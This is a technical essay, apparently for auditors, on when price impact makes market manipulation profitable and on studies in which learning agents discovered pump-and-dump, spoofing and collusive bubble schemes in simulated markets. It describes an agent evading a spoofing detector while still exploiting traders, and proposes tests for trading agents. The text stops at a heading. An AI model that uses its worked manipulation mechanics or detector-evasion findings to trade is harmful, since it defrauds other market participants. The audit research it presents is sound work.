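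The calculation divides price impact into a permanent part, which remains for later trades, and a temporary part, which changes only the price of the trade that causes it. If a buyer pays an average of 100.06 for shares priced at 100.00, and the price then settles at 100.04, the permanent impact is 0.04 and the temporary impact is 0.02.

Dynamic arbitrage is a round trip with a positive expected profit that comes from its own price impact. The trader needs no information about the company and no forecast. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out which kinds of price impact allow it. They call it "price manipulation", but their definition does not require intent or deception, so a round trip that meets it is not necessarily illegal.

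### Why the shape of price impact matters

Permanent impact is linear if doubling the size of a trade doubles how far it moves the price. Buying nine shares then raises the price by as much as selling nine lowers it, however the trader splits the orders. Impact is concave if each extra share in a trade moves the price less than the one before. For example, if a trade moves the price by the square root of its size, in cents, nine purchases of one share raise the price by 9 cents, but a single sale of nine shares lowers it by only 3 cents. A trader can use this difference by buying slowly and selling fast.

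Huberman and Stanzl prove that if permanent impact stays the same over time and traders can trade often enough, only linear impact rules out dynamic arbitrage. In their proof, a trader buys over many periods and then sells over many periods. Each purchase raises the value of everything the trader already holds, so the gain grows with the square of the number of trades. Trading costs grow more slowly, so the gain exceeds them if the trader makes enough trades.

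Linear impact rules out profitable manipulation only if the trader also bears enough of the price change. Suppose a purchase moves the price from 100.00 to 100.10 but the trader still pays 100.00. The trader can buy repeatedly on these terms, then sell at a profit by getting the price before each sale lowers it. Huberman and Stanzl show that no round trip is profitable if impact is linear and the trader bears at least half of the permanent price change each trade causes. In this example, the buyer would have to pay at least 100.05. An order that used up offers spread evenly between the old and new prices would fill at about that price on average.

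Linear impact can also make manipulation profitable if it changes during the day. In one of their examples, a share starts at $10. Each unit bought raises the price by $1 in the first two periods, and trades in the third period have no impact. A trader who buys one unit at $11 and another at $12 can sell both at $12 and gain $1. An auditor should therefore estimate impact separately for different times of day, since a daily average would hide this opportunity.

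Manipulation is not always profitable when price impact is concave. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) reports that sustained manipulation cycles in a simulated market disappeared when linear impact replaced square-root impact. But *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (Itkin, 2026) describes a market with approximately square-root impact in which round trips are not profitable on average. A large order in this market moves the price far enough to bring in traders on the opposite side, who absorb a growing share of the order. Itkin has not yet fitted the model to market data, but the model shows that an auditor cannot infer dynamic arbitrage from the square-root law alone.

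### How decay changes the answer

After a large order ends, the price usually moves part or all of the way back. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, showed that only some combinations of how impact varies with trading rate and how it decays rule out dynamic arbitrage. For example, if impact decays exponentially, losing the same fraction every second, it must be linear in the trading rate to rule out dynamic arbitrage.

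Gatheral (2008) gives a numerical example in the slides *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*. Impact depends on the square root of the trading speed, and 37% of it remains after a time equal to the length of the round trip. The trader buys at a speed of 0.2 for five-sixths of the round trip and sells at a speed of 1 for the rest. The expected profit is 0.0017.

The same trades lose money if impact instead decays with the square root of time. This kind of decay is fastest just after a trade. By the time the trader sells, much of the rise from the early purchases has gone, but the rapid sales push the price down at nearly full strength.

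More generally, suppose impact is proportional to the trading speed raised to the power $\delta$, and decays in proportion to $1/\tau^{\gamma}$ after a time $\tau$. Ruling out dynamic arbitrage then requires

$$\gamma + \delta \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma \ge 2 - \frac{\log 3}{\log 2} \approx 0.415.$$

Gatheral cites estimates from earlier studies of about 0.6 for $\delta$ and 0.4 for $\gamma$. They add up to exactly 1, and 0.4 is just below the second limit, so a small error in either estimate could reverse the auditor's answer.

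Meeting both conditions is not enough either. Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014), in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, used a computer to search for the cheapest way to buy shares in markets that met them. Some of the plans had a negative expected cost, meaning that the buyer could expect to profit from their own price impact. These plans combined short bursts of buying with long periods of slow selling. They disappeared when the researchers added a bid-ask spread, or made very fast trading disproportionately expensive, as it is in real markets.

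### A round trip in 21 steps

The pump-and-dump that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent to perform took place in a market simple enough to check by hand. Permanent impact in this market never decays. If the agent trades a quantity $v_t$ at step $t$, with purchases positive and sales negative, the market price becomes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad f(v) = \theta\,\operatorname{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta},$$

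and the agent trades at $S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t$. The parameters are $\theta = 0.0001$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.0003$, so permanent impact is extremely concave. The noise averages zero and drops out of the expected cash at the end of a round trip of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(q_t\,f(v_t) - \kappa\,v_t^2\right).$$

Here $q_t$ is the number of shares the agent holds just after step $t$. The first part of the formula multiplies each price change by that holding, and the second part is the cost of trading. The agent makes money by raising the price while it holds many shares and lowering it while it holds few.

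In the simplest case the agent trades at only two speeds. Suppose it buys $\alpha$ units in each of the first 18 steps and sells $6\alpha$ in each of the last three. The formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{21}] = 0.01495\,\alpha^{1.1} - 0.0378\,\alpha^{2}.$$

The expected gain is largest, at 0.00104, when $\alpha$ is about 0.18. No other division of the 21 steps into steady buying and then steady selling earns more. With linear impact ($\delta = 1$) and the other parameters unchanged, the same trades give $-0.0315\,\alpha^2$, a loss at any size.

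| Units bought per step | Expected cash, concave impact | Expected cash, linear impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.00046 | −0.00008 |
| 0.18 | +0.00104 | −0.00102 |
| 0.30 | +0.00057 | −0.00284 |
| 0.50 | −0.00248 | −0.00788 |

The linear result does not depend on the two-speed pattern. For any round trip under linear impact, the formula simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[X_T] = \left(\frac{\theta}{2} - \kappa\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2.$$

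This is never positive if $\kappa$ is at least half of $\theta$, which is the condition Huberman and Stanzl found. Here $\kappa$ is six times that minimum.

Under concave impact, raising $\kappa$ cannot remove the opportunity completely. As trades get smaller, their cost falls faster than the gain, so some size is always profitable. A bid-ask spread is more effective because its cost per unit does not shrink with trade size. If every trade cost an extra 0.00016 per unit, the gain at 0.18 units would disappear. Above about 0.00026, the 18-and-3 pattern would lose money at any size. An agent trained in a simulator that leaves out the spread could therefore learn a scheme that would fail in a real market.

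### The cash gain comes at the end

An agent that measures profit in cash waits a long time for this gain. The table shows the trip step by step when the agent buys 0.18 units per step, with amounts in ten-thousandths. The cash column compares the price of each trade with the starting price and leaves out the much larger sum that the agent pays for the shares. The other column also values the shares the agent still holds at the current market price.

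| After step | Expected gain in cash | Expected gain including shares at the market price |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −6.3 | +5.9 |
| 18 | −25.0 | +24.2 |
| 19 | −12.1 | +18.5 |
| 20 | −0.3 | +13.9 |
| 21 | +10.4 | +10.4 |

Measured in cash, the trip shows a loss until the last of its 21 steps. An agent that gave no weight to the last three steps would have no reason to make the first 18 purchases. But with a mark-to-market reward, each purchase looks profitable immediately, and after step 18 the apparent gain is more than twice the real one.

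The auditor should therefore calculate the gain over the whole scheme, then compare the time until that gain arrives with the agent's effective horizon. If the calculation ended at step 18, the auditor would find either a loss or an inflated profit, depending on how they valued the shares.

### Learning against estimating

Tsaknaki and colleagues asked whether a trader could find such a scheme without knowing the parameters, and compared two ways of searching for it.

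One method was reinforcement learning. The agent saw only its holding, the current step and the price, and practised for 500 episodes. The other started with the correct equations and estimated $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\kappa$ from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each executed at a steady pace. It then searched for the most profitable round trip under those estimates. The researchers tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulated trips. The table gives the average cash from a trip, in ten-thousandths.

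| Volatility | Learning agent, 500 episodes | Estimated model, 500 orders | Estimated model, 5,000 orders | Best two-speed trip, true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 |
| Medium (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 |

At low volatility, the estimated model earned more than the agent, but it needed ten times as much data. At medium volatility, the agent earned more, even when the model was estimated from 5,000 orders. At high volatility, neither the model nor the agent made a profit distinguishable from luck. When estimated from only 500 orders, the model lost money on average at every volatility level.

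Even the smallest of those losses, at low volatility, is more than 40 times the average gain from the best strategy the researchers found with the true parameters. This suggests that many of the trades were far too large, probably because some estimates made trading look much cheaper than it was. The concavity was also hard to estimate. At medium volatility, the estimate from 5,000 orders put $\delta$ at 0.48, when the true value was 0.1. An auditor who estimates these parameters from a firm's trading records will face the same problem.

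The agent did not find the best scheme. At a steady pace, its pattern of 20 purchases and one sale can earn at most 0.0005, about what the agent earned and half of what 18 purchases and three sales can earn.

The high level of volatility is the realistic one, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's shares in April 2018. The other two levels are between five and nine times lower. The expected gain is the same at every level because the noise averages zero, but higher volatility makes the gain harder to detect in simulations. At the realistic level, an auditor would need about 77,000 simulated 18-and-3 trips to find an average gain twice as large as its standard error, compared with about 1,100 at the low level. The formula gives the expected gain without simulating any trips, so the auditor should use it wherever the parameters are known.

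One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers repeated the whole estimation procedure 100 times but did not do this for the learning agent, so the agent's result may depend on a lucky training run.

The other problem is the reward. At each step the agent received

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2,$$

which adds the price of each purchase when a calculation of cash would subtract it. The agent was therefore not training to maximise the profit in the table. The version with the sign reversed does not settle why the agent traded as it did, because selling first brings in cash immediately and has the same expected profit as buying first. The experiment shows that a learning agent can arrive at a profitable manipulation with very little information, but it is weak evidence that the agent did so because the manipulation was profitable.

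### What an auditor may conclude

A positive result means that manipulation is profitable in the auditor's model of the market. If the market being modelled is the simulator in which the agent trained, the result can be close to certain, because the auditor can read the parameters from the code. The firm should then correct the simulator and retrain the agent. The auditor still has to check what the agent does, because it may not have found the opportunity.

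A positive result for a real market deserves more suspicion. Huberman and Stanzl point out that if estimates seem to show dynamic arbitrage, either traders have left money unclaimed or the model is wrong. There are several ways for it to be wrong:

- **Concavity.** From about 190,000 large futures orders, *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) estimates an exponent of 0.48. Putting that into the 21-step market in place of 0.1 cuts the best two-speed gain from 0.00104 to about 0.00007. The estimate comes from a model in which impact decays, so this is only a rough comparison.
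- **Decay.** The data in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2014) are consistent with impact disappearing completely. But the same study warns that concavity is hard to separate from decay. An almost linear model fitted to permanent square-root impact over five days could wrongly show a decay of about 60%.
- **What impact depends on.** In the 21-step market, it depends on the size of each trade. *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) shows that permanent impact can be concave without dynamic arbitrage if it depends on the total quantity traded so far.
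- **Other traders.** They never adapt in the 21-step market. In a model discussed in *Trading with market resistance and concave price impact* (2026), some traders detect a large order and work out how far it has distorted the price. They could sell to a manipulator who was still buying, which would reduce the gain.

A zero result is more conclusive when it comes from a proof than from a computer search. If impact is linear and constant, and costs are high enough, the proof covers every possible round trip in that product. With concave impact, the auditor usually has to search by computer and can miss profitable trips. Tsaknaki and colleagues started their search from 500 random points because different starting points led to different strategies.

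Finding no profit from manipulation in one product can also miss gains in another. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, buying a share of company A raises its price by $1 and that of company B by 50 cents, but buying B raises only B's price. A trader buys three shares of B, then eight of A, and sells them in the same order, losing $8 on A and gaining $9 on B for a net profit of $1. Each share's impact on its own price is linear, so testing the shares one at a time would not find this profit. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) extends the analysis to several products with decaying impact.

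Contracts tied to a benchmark matter even more, because their owner gains from a price change without selling any shares. In the 21-step market with linear impact, buying 0.18 units a step for 18 steps and then selling loses 0.00102. By step 18 the purchases have raised the price by 0.00032. If the owner also holds a contract on four units that settles at that price, the contract gains 0.0013, so the scheme is profitable overall. The auditor should therefore add to the formula the owner's outside exposure multiplied by the expected price change at settlement.

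The calculation also leaves out spoofing, since only completed trades move the price in these models. Spoofing aside, if the calculation includes the owner's other positions and still finds no profit from manipulation, costly trades that move the price are harder to explain as a search for real profit. If an agent keeps making them, the auditor should check whether its reward uses a price it can move, whether its owner has a position missing from the records, and whether the agent is just trading badly.

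## What learning agents have done in simulated markets

A calculation can show that manipulation would be profitable in a market, but not that a learning agent would discover it, so several researchers have trained agents in simulated markets and observed what they learned. The results are weaker evidence that agents discover manipulation themselves when the researchers supplied more of the scheme, either in the agent's list of actions or in the behavior of the other traders.

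### Manipulation as a ready-made action

In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) built nearly all of the manipulation into the actions available to their agent. The agent manages two futures contracts in a rising market and tries to reach a target level of growth at the lowest transaction cost. It can buy or sell either contract, honestly or manipulatively, or do nothing. A "manipulative buy" is a single action that places a large false sell order, cancels it and buys at the lower price.

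Martínez-Miranda and colleagues model the market as a small grid on which each move is a completed trade. One square is blocked because too few people are trading a contract, and a manipulative action moves the blockage. The rules of the grid make manipulation work, and there are no other traders who could stop believing the false orders. The researchers wanted to know which incentives make spoofing attractive. Such a model can help a regulator work that out, but it can't show that an agent would invent spoofing.

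In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta ran a genetic algorithm in an artificial market. The algorithm, which breeds each new generation of candidates from the most profitable of the last, arrived at a pump-and-dump pattern that he had not given it.

### Byrd's agent, which found spoofing

David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* gives the agent the steps of a spoof as separate actions and leaves it to combine them. The simulated market has 1,010 other traders. Of these, 500 trade more or less at random around a private valuation, and 500 trade when the price differs from their own estimate. The other ten are fast traders that predict short-term price moves from the order book, so they are the only ones a false order can directly mislead.

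Byrd first programmed a spoofer by hand. It buys shares, places large bids just below the best bid and keeps moving them so that they don't fill. Once the price has risen, it sells the shares and cancels the bids. He ran it through 1,160 simulated days with various settings, including 200 days in an honest mode without the false bids.

He used the data from these runs to train a spoofing recogniser. He cut every trader's orders and cancellations into sequences of 20 and labelled a sequence as spoofing if it came from the spoofer in its dishonest mode. About 3% of the 2.6 million sequences were labelled as spoofing. The neural network he chose uses only whether each message is an order or a cancellation and whether it concerns buying or selling. He held back a fifth of the data for testing, and on that data the network missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alerts.

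The recogniser's performance is suspiciously good. Detectors trained on real order books do far worse, and this one ignores the price and size of every order. It probably learned to recognise behaviour that only one program in the market showed. Byrd does not list a market maker among the other traders, and the recogniser might well have flagged one that often cancelled its orders.

He then replaced the spoofer with a Q-learning agent. Its input is up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it holds shares, whether selling now would meet its profit target, and whether the market has moved since it placed an order. It can buy immediately, place a bid below the market, cancel its orders, replace an old bid with a new one, sell, or do nothing. Its reward is the cash gain or loss when it sells, minus a small fee for each message.

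No single action is a spoof, although the action that replaces an old bid is very useful for spoofing. Byrd also fixed the size of the agent's bids, so the agent did not have to learn that large bids work better.

A version of the agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing earned an average of $405 a day. With the full list of actions and ten simulated days of training, the agent earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its bids. Byrd concludes from two results that it had learned to spoof. Its average score from the recogniser was 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of its profit came from the traders who read the order book. The agent also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably on days when somebody accepted its large bids.

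### Did the remedy stop the spoofing?

Byrd tried two ways of using the recogniser to change what the agent learns. In reward shaping, he multiplies the reward for a profitable sale by one minus the recogniser's score:

$$r' = r\,(1 - s).$$

A gain of $1,000 counts as $100 if the score $s$ is 0.9. In action reranking, the recogniser scores each possible next action before the agent chooses, and the agent's estimate of that action's value shrinks by the same factor. This backfires when the estimate is negative, because shrinking −2 to −0.2 makes the suspicious action more likely.

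The last column below is the combined average daily loss of the ten traders who read the order book, calculated from Byrd's figures. Those figures are evidently averages per trader, because everyone's gains and losses cancel almost exactly if they are read that way.

| Agent | Recogniser's average score | Agent's daily profit | Order-book readers' combined daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | $517 | $13,000 |
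| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | $14,000 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | $48,627 | $1.44 million |
| Unrestricted learner, bids for 2,500 shares | 0.755 | $61,764 | $7.02 million |
| Learner with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | $0.79 million |
| Learner with action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | $0.77 million |

Both remedies cut the recogniser's score by more than 90% and profit by about two-thirds. Byrd concludes that the agents remained profitable without learning to spoof, but he acknowledges that he equates spoofing with a high recogniser score.

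The order-book readers' losses suggest that the corrected agents may still have learned to mislead them, in sequences that the recogniser does not flag. The readers lost about 60 times as much to these agents as to the honest rules, and more than half as much as they lost to the fixed spoofing rules. The agents earned 40 times as much as the honest rules, largely from the same victims as the spoofing rules. Some of the readers' losses may come from sincere bids, which the honest rules never place.

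Spoofing can also still earn a much larger shaped reward than honest trading. A strategy that earns $61,764 and has a recogniser score of 0.755 receives a reward of about $15,000, 37 times what the restricted learner earned. The score would have to exceed 0.993 before honest trading paid better. Scores at the moment of sale may have been higher than the average, which would explain why the agent changed its behaviour at all.

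The unrestricted learner's profit was less than 1% of what traders who read the order book lost. Nearly all the rest went to traders who ignore the book. An auditor who measured the harm by the learner's profit would therefore have underestimated it about a hundredfold.

Byrd gives no value for the discount factor, but it can't have been zero. The agent gets no reward until it sells, so with a discount factor of zero it would have no reason to buy shares at all. Ending each episode at the market close would not have prevented the scheme, because it takes place within one day.

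### When a market maker would learn to spoof

Byrd's result comes from one training method in one simulated market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas ask more generally in what kind of market spoofing is part of the best strategy. In such a market, any algorithm good enough to find that strategy will learn to spoof.

Their market maker knows only its inventory (the units it holds or owes) and whether the book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. A book is buy-heavy if the best bid has more than twice the quantity of the best offer. At each step, the market maker can place a small or large limit order on either side, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Unfilled orders expire at the end of the step. The reward is

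$$\text{change in wealth} - \alpha q^2,$$

where $q$ is the inventory after the step and $\alpha$ measures how much the market maker dislikes holding it. Wealth includes the inventory at the mid-price, which the agent's orders do not move in this model, so it cannot earn a reward by pushing up the value of its own holdings.

Spoofing here means placing a large order on one side and following it with an order on the other. It works because the balance of the book affects how quickly orders fill. Cartea and colleagues estimated the chance that an order at the best price would fill within five seconds, using Nasdaq data from April 2023. These are their figures for Cisco shares:

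| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Buy order | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

They prove that some values of $\alpha$ make spoofing part of the best strategy if three conditions hold:

- Sell orders fill more often as the book shifts from sell-heavy to buy-heavy, and buy orders less often.
- In a buy-heavy book, sell orders fill more often than buy orders.
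- In a sell-heavy book, buy orders fill more often than sell orders.

The Cisco figures meet all three conditions. So do the figures for Apple, Amazon, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla over five seconds, one second and half a second, with one trivial exception. Over one second, buy orders for Tesla fill 26.60% of the time in a neutral book and 26.61% in a buy-heavy one. The exception doesn't rule out spoofing in Tesla, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

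Tolerance for inventory matters because the false order might fill. Suppose a market maker wants to sell Cisco shares in a sell-heavy book. If it offers a unit in two successive steps and the book stays sell-heavy, it has a 13% chance of selling. If it places a large bid first and the book becomes buy-heavy, its offer in the next step has a 17.7% chance of filling. But there is an 18.5% chance that the bid fills first and leaves it with another unit. A market maker that is strongly averse to inventory won't take that risk, but a tolerant one may benefit from the extra unit because it can earn the spread by selling it quickly. For the same reason, a narrower spread makes spoofing less attractive, and with no spread, spoofing is never the best strategy.

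The tolerant market maker is hard to classify legally. In Cartea and colleagues' Amazon example, spoofing is worthwhile only when the market maker would prefer its large order to fill. Such an order does not meet the American definition of spoofing, although it could still count as a misleading signal under European law. In their Cisco example, the market maker may prefer the order to fill or not to fill, depending on $\alpha$.

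This study gives the clearest evidence that a very short horizon is enough for spoofing. In the model, a small bid and a large bid earn the same expected reward in the current step, so the large bid's only advantage is its effect on the next step. The proof holds for any discount factor above zero. Spoofing strategies also appeared when trading stopped after a fixed number of steps.

Cartea and colleagues derive a threshold for $\alpha$ above which spoofing cannot be the best strategy. The threshold will seldom help an auditor clear an agent, because it is too high. Their formula implies that it is always more than 0.6 times the spread divided by the number of units held, while they say that a practical value of $\alpha$ is several orders of magnitude smaller than the spread. If $\alpha$ were a thousandth of the spread, an auditor could use the threshold to clear the agent only when the agent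 held more than 600 units.

The Nasdaq test assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy, which a real one may not. It also measures how fast orders fill when the book becomes unbalanced for ordinary reasons. News might cause both the imbalance and the rush to trade, in which case a false order would produce only the imbalance. The main model assumes that a large order always tilts the book by the next step. The researchers relax this assumption and find that the conditions still apply if the order has a meaningful effect on the balance, but the fill rates alone cannot show that it does.

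Auditing one agent at a time may not be enough either. When two market makers in the model learned while trading against each other, they began to coordinate, with one or both taking advantage of the other's false orders.

### Planning agents and trend followers

Two studies by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji also examine coordination. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) models speculators with private information as learning algorithms, which earn more than they would under competition, without any agreement or communication. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein describes their method as "reactive Q-learning" because the algorithms only react to earlier results.

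Reactive algorithms can still take future profit into account. When there was little random trading in the market, the algorithms traded cautiously and gave up immediate profit because they had learned that pushing the price past a certain threshold would make the others trade aggressively.

The later study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), gives the algorithms a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will change the conditions they face tomorrow. The market also contains trend followers, as well as arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices. When good news arrives, the planning algorithms buy together and push the price higher than the news justifies. Trend followers then buy too, and the algorithms sell to them.

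Suppose the news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. A trader who relies only on the news buys at about $101 on average and gains $1 a share. Two planners keep buying until the price reaches $104, paying $102 on average. Trend followers then push the price to $107, and the planners sell as it falls, at an average of $105, gaining $3 a share. Every share they bought above $102 cost more than it was worth, so the plan makes sense only to a trader who expects trend followers to push the price higher.

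Groups have trouble keeping to such plans. At $107, each planner has an incentive to sell before the others. If one stops buying early and no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. Dou reports that the algorithms nevertheless learned to coordinate through rules that respond to price thresholds. They settled on creating bubbles when trend following was strong. Slides from a talk by Goldstein (2026) describe the selling that follows as a crash-like reversal.

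In Goldstein's account, reactive learners did not follow this path. An auditor should therefore find out whether an agent has a planning module, whatever its stated objective. Goldstein does not say how far ahead the algorithms plan or how strong trend following has to be, so an auditor can't work out from the account how short a horizon would prevent the bubbles. Because the algorithms pursue long-horizon objectives, this is weaker evidence than the market-making study about agents with short-horizon objectives.

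### A 222-day cycle from an agent that cannot plan

Zhou and colleagues generated 40 versions of a small neural network at a time, ran each through 2,000 simulated trading days, and used the best performers to produce the next 40. They repeated this for 800 generations, using no value estimates or planning module. Each day, the network received seven numbers, including its holding, the recent price change and the distance between the price and the share's true value, which a real trader would not know. Its output determined how much it bought and sold.

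The winning network repeated a cycle of about 222 days. It bought for 26 days and then spent 38 days buying and selling at the same time, which the simulator treats as pushing the price up. After that it sold for 130 days and waited for 28. Its average return over 20 runs was 37.7%.

According to an appendix, the original training also rewarded the network for completing cycles. The claim that the strategy arose spontaneously therefore depends on a network retrained on final return alone, which still produced between 6 and 11 cycles.

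The conclusion that manipulation cycles need square-root price impact is less secure. Zhou and colleagues approximated the market with two equations, and the cycles disappeared when they made impact linear, but they report no agent trained under linear impact. They also describe the market without the agent inconsistently under linear impact, as unconditionally stable in the abstract but unstable under moderate herding in the main text. Networks with less capital than the equations require for cycles still found profitable strategies, so square-root impact may be necessary for a repeating cycle but not for a profitable scheme.

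It is also unclear whether the agent exploited anybody. The market has 20,000 retail traders who follow recent price changes, but in the equations their combined demand is only about 1/140 of the agent's. Changing how strongly they herd made little difference to the agent's profit. Like the agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained, this one seems to have profited mainly from the simulator's price formula.

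The experiment still matters for agents with short objectives because of how the network learned. A simpler network with no memory did at least as well, with an average return of 50%. It computes each day's orders from that day's inputs, without planning ahead, so an auditor who examined any one day's decision would find no plan. Choosing networks by their return over 2,000 days was enough to produce a scheme lasting most of a trading year. Choosing them by their profit from a single session would have given such a slow scheme no advantage.

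### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein considers the results of experiments on algorithms quite credible for real markets. He argues that people may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, but algorithms "do not know the difference between the two".

This is reasonable as far as the learning method goes, because a Q-learning program given the same inputs and rewards will learn in the same way whether the market is real or simulated. None of these experiments used a language model, though, which might infer from its instructions or data that a market is simulated. The larger difficulty is that the agent's inputs and rewards depend on the other traders, whose behavior the researchers chose.

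| Study | What the agent could observe | How far ahead its objective ran | Who was on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | Its progress towards a growth target | Until it reached the target | No individual traders, only fixed rules |
| *Learning Not to Spoof* | Up to seven facts about prices and its own position and orders | At least until it sold its shares | 1,010 programmed traders, ten of whom read the order book |
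| Cartea and colleagues | Its inventory and the balance of the book | Without limit in the main model, with later rewards discounted | Fill rates estimated from Nasdaq data |
| Dou | Private information about the asset, among other things | A long but unstated period | Trend followers and constrained arbitrageurs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Seven numbers, including the distance from the true value | 2,000 days, without discounting | 20,000 herding traders with little influence |

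In Byrd's simulation, nine of the ten order-book readers lost an average of $756,587 each a day when the unrestricted learner placed bids for 2,500 shares, and they could not change their methods or leave. Real firms would stop trusting the book long before losing that much, and spoofing would become less profitable. The bubbles in Dou's market similarly depend on strong trend following. If the trend followers learned to expect the crash, the planners would have fewer buyers.

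The fill rates from Nasdaq are the best evidence that real traders respond to the balance of buy and sell orders in the book in a way a spoofer could exploit. The prosecuted cases also support this, since Michael Coscia's false orders attracted trades. A learning agent could therefore plausibly discover spoofing in a real market. The simulations are much less useful for predicting how often this would happen or how much the agent would earn.

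A finding that an agent does not spoof in simulation may not hold in live markets either, because an agent trained among traders who ignore the order book could still learn to spoof from live trades.

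## Testing a trading agent and the controls around it

An auditor with access to an agent and a simulator can run the same market twice, changing one condition the second time, and see whether the agent's orders or profits change. The six steps below build on this method. Published studies of trading programs have used three of them, and the other three are proposals that extend published work.

| Step | Status | What a result would show | What could mislead |
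|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the agent's legitimate task | Published | Which orders the task explains | Wording that encourages or discourages rule-breaking |
| 2. Run the agent on matched market paths, with and without a price response to its orders | Published | How much the agent gains from moving prices | Honest traders can gain from moving prices too |
| 3. Remove the related position that would gain | Proposed | Whether that position explains costly trades | Hedging stops as well when the position goes |
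| 4. Lengthen the delay between set-up and payoff until behaviour stops changing | Proposed, adapted from a published test | The agent's effective horizon | Slow schemes are harder to learn |
| 5. Repeat on unseen paths | Published | Whether the findings hold in new conditions | All the paths may be unrealistic in the same way |
| 6. Compare with live records | Proposed | Whether the agent trades in the market as it did in the test | Gates, new model versions, and agents that recognise tests |

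### Stating the task and matching the markets

*TradeGauntlet*, published in November 2026, is a simulated order book for testing trading agents and the controls around them. It is the best worked example of the published steps. Each language-model agent gets one of two legitimate tasks, either to buy 40 lots at low cost or to quote on both sides of the book without holding or owing more than 30 lots. The task determines which orders need an explanation. Large sell orders are normal for a market maker but odd for an agent that only has to buy.

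The wording of the task can affect an agent's test results. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, gave language models $100,000 of simulated cash and logged every order before a rule check accepted or rejected it. The check enforced rules such as daily price limits but did not cover manipulation. When the prompt gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an aggressive persona, the check rejected 14.6% of its orders, compared with 3.2% for a conservative persona. The price paths also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, the auditor should use the firm's real instructions and tools. *Position* (2026) argues more generally for testing an agent in its environment instead of the model alone.

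In TradeGauntlet, a market path is the sequence of outside price moves and background orders that the simulator generates before trading starts. The auditor runs the agent on the same path twice. In one run, other traders' quotes move when the agent's orders unbalance the book. In the other run, they don't. The gain from the price response is

$$D = V_{\text{resp}} - V_{\text{unresp}},$$

where $V$ is the agent's final wealth after fees. The simulator values any remaining holdings at an underlying price that the agent cannot move, so the agent can't inflate $V$ by pushing up the price of what it holds.

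$D$ measures how far a result depends on moving the price, so a positive $D$ does not prove manipulation. In one setting, an honest market maker that changed its quotes slowly had a $D$ of 10.7 tick-lots (a tick-lot is one tick of price on one lot), higher than that of any manipulative strategy there. The manipulative strategies lost money overall, because the price response only reduced their trading losses. The auditor therefore needs other evidence to decide whether an agent's orders were misleading.

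A reinforcement learning agent that has finished training may place the same orders in both markets, because it never trained in one where prices don't respond to its orders. It would gain less in that market. To find out whether the price response taught it a tactic, the auditor would have to train new copies in each market. A language-model agent can adapt during a session, but its replies vary from run to run, so the auditor should repeat each condition several times to learn how much of a difference chance alone produces.

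### What the language-model agents did

TradeGauntlet ran 1,440 sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, both made by Anthropic. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its open orders, its trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. The task, the price response and the gate varied across sessions, and some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

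Fixed rules checked the orders for three patterns associated with spoofing and layering, and for self-matches, in which an account trades with itself. Every alert in the 1,680 sessions was a self-match in the market-making task, when a model's order traded against one of its own quotes. The European Union lists trades that leave real ownership unchanged, as these do, as an indicator of manipulation, but these look more like carelessness than deliberate manipulation.

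| Market-making sessions without a gate | Alerts with the task alone | Alerts with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 2 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| Sonnet | 10 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts without detectably reducing its trading. It had no detectable effect on Haiku's alerts, which were already rare, but it cut Haiku's two-sided trades (the smaller of the quantities it bought and sold) by about a fifth. Switching on the price response had no detectable effect on either model's alerts or trades as a market maker, so there is no sign that the models were exploiting it.

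In a separate test, the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy, and it refused in all 240 rounds. This is weak evidence about how it would trade, because a model can refuse an explicit request to manipulate a market and still trade manipulatively while pursuing a profit target.

### How a gate can guarantee zero alerts

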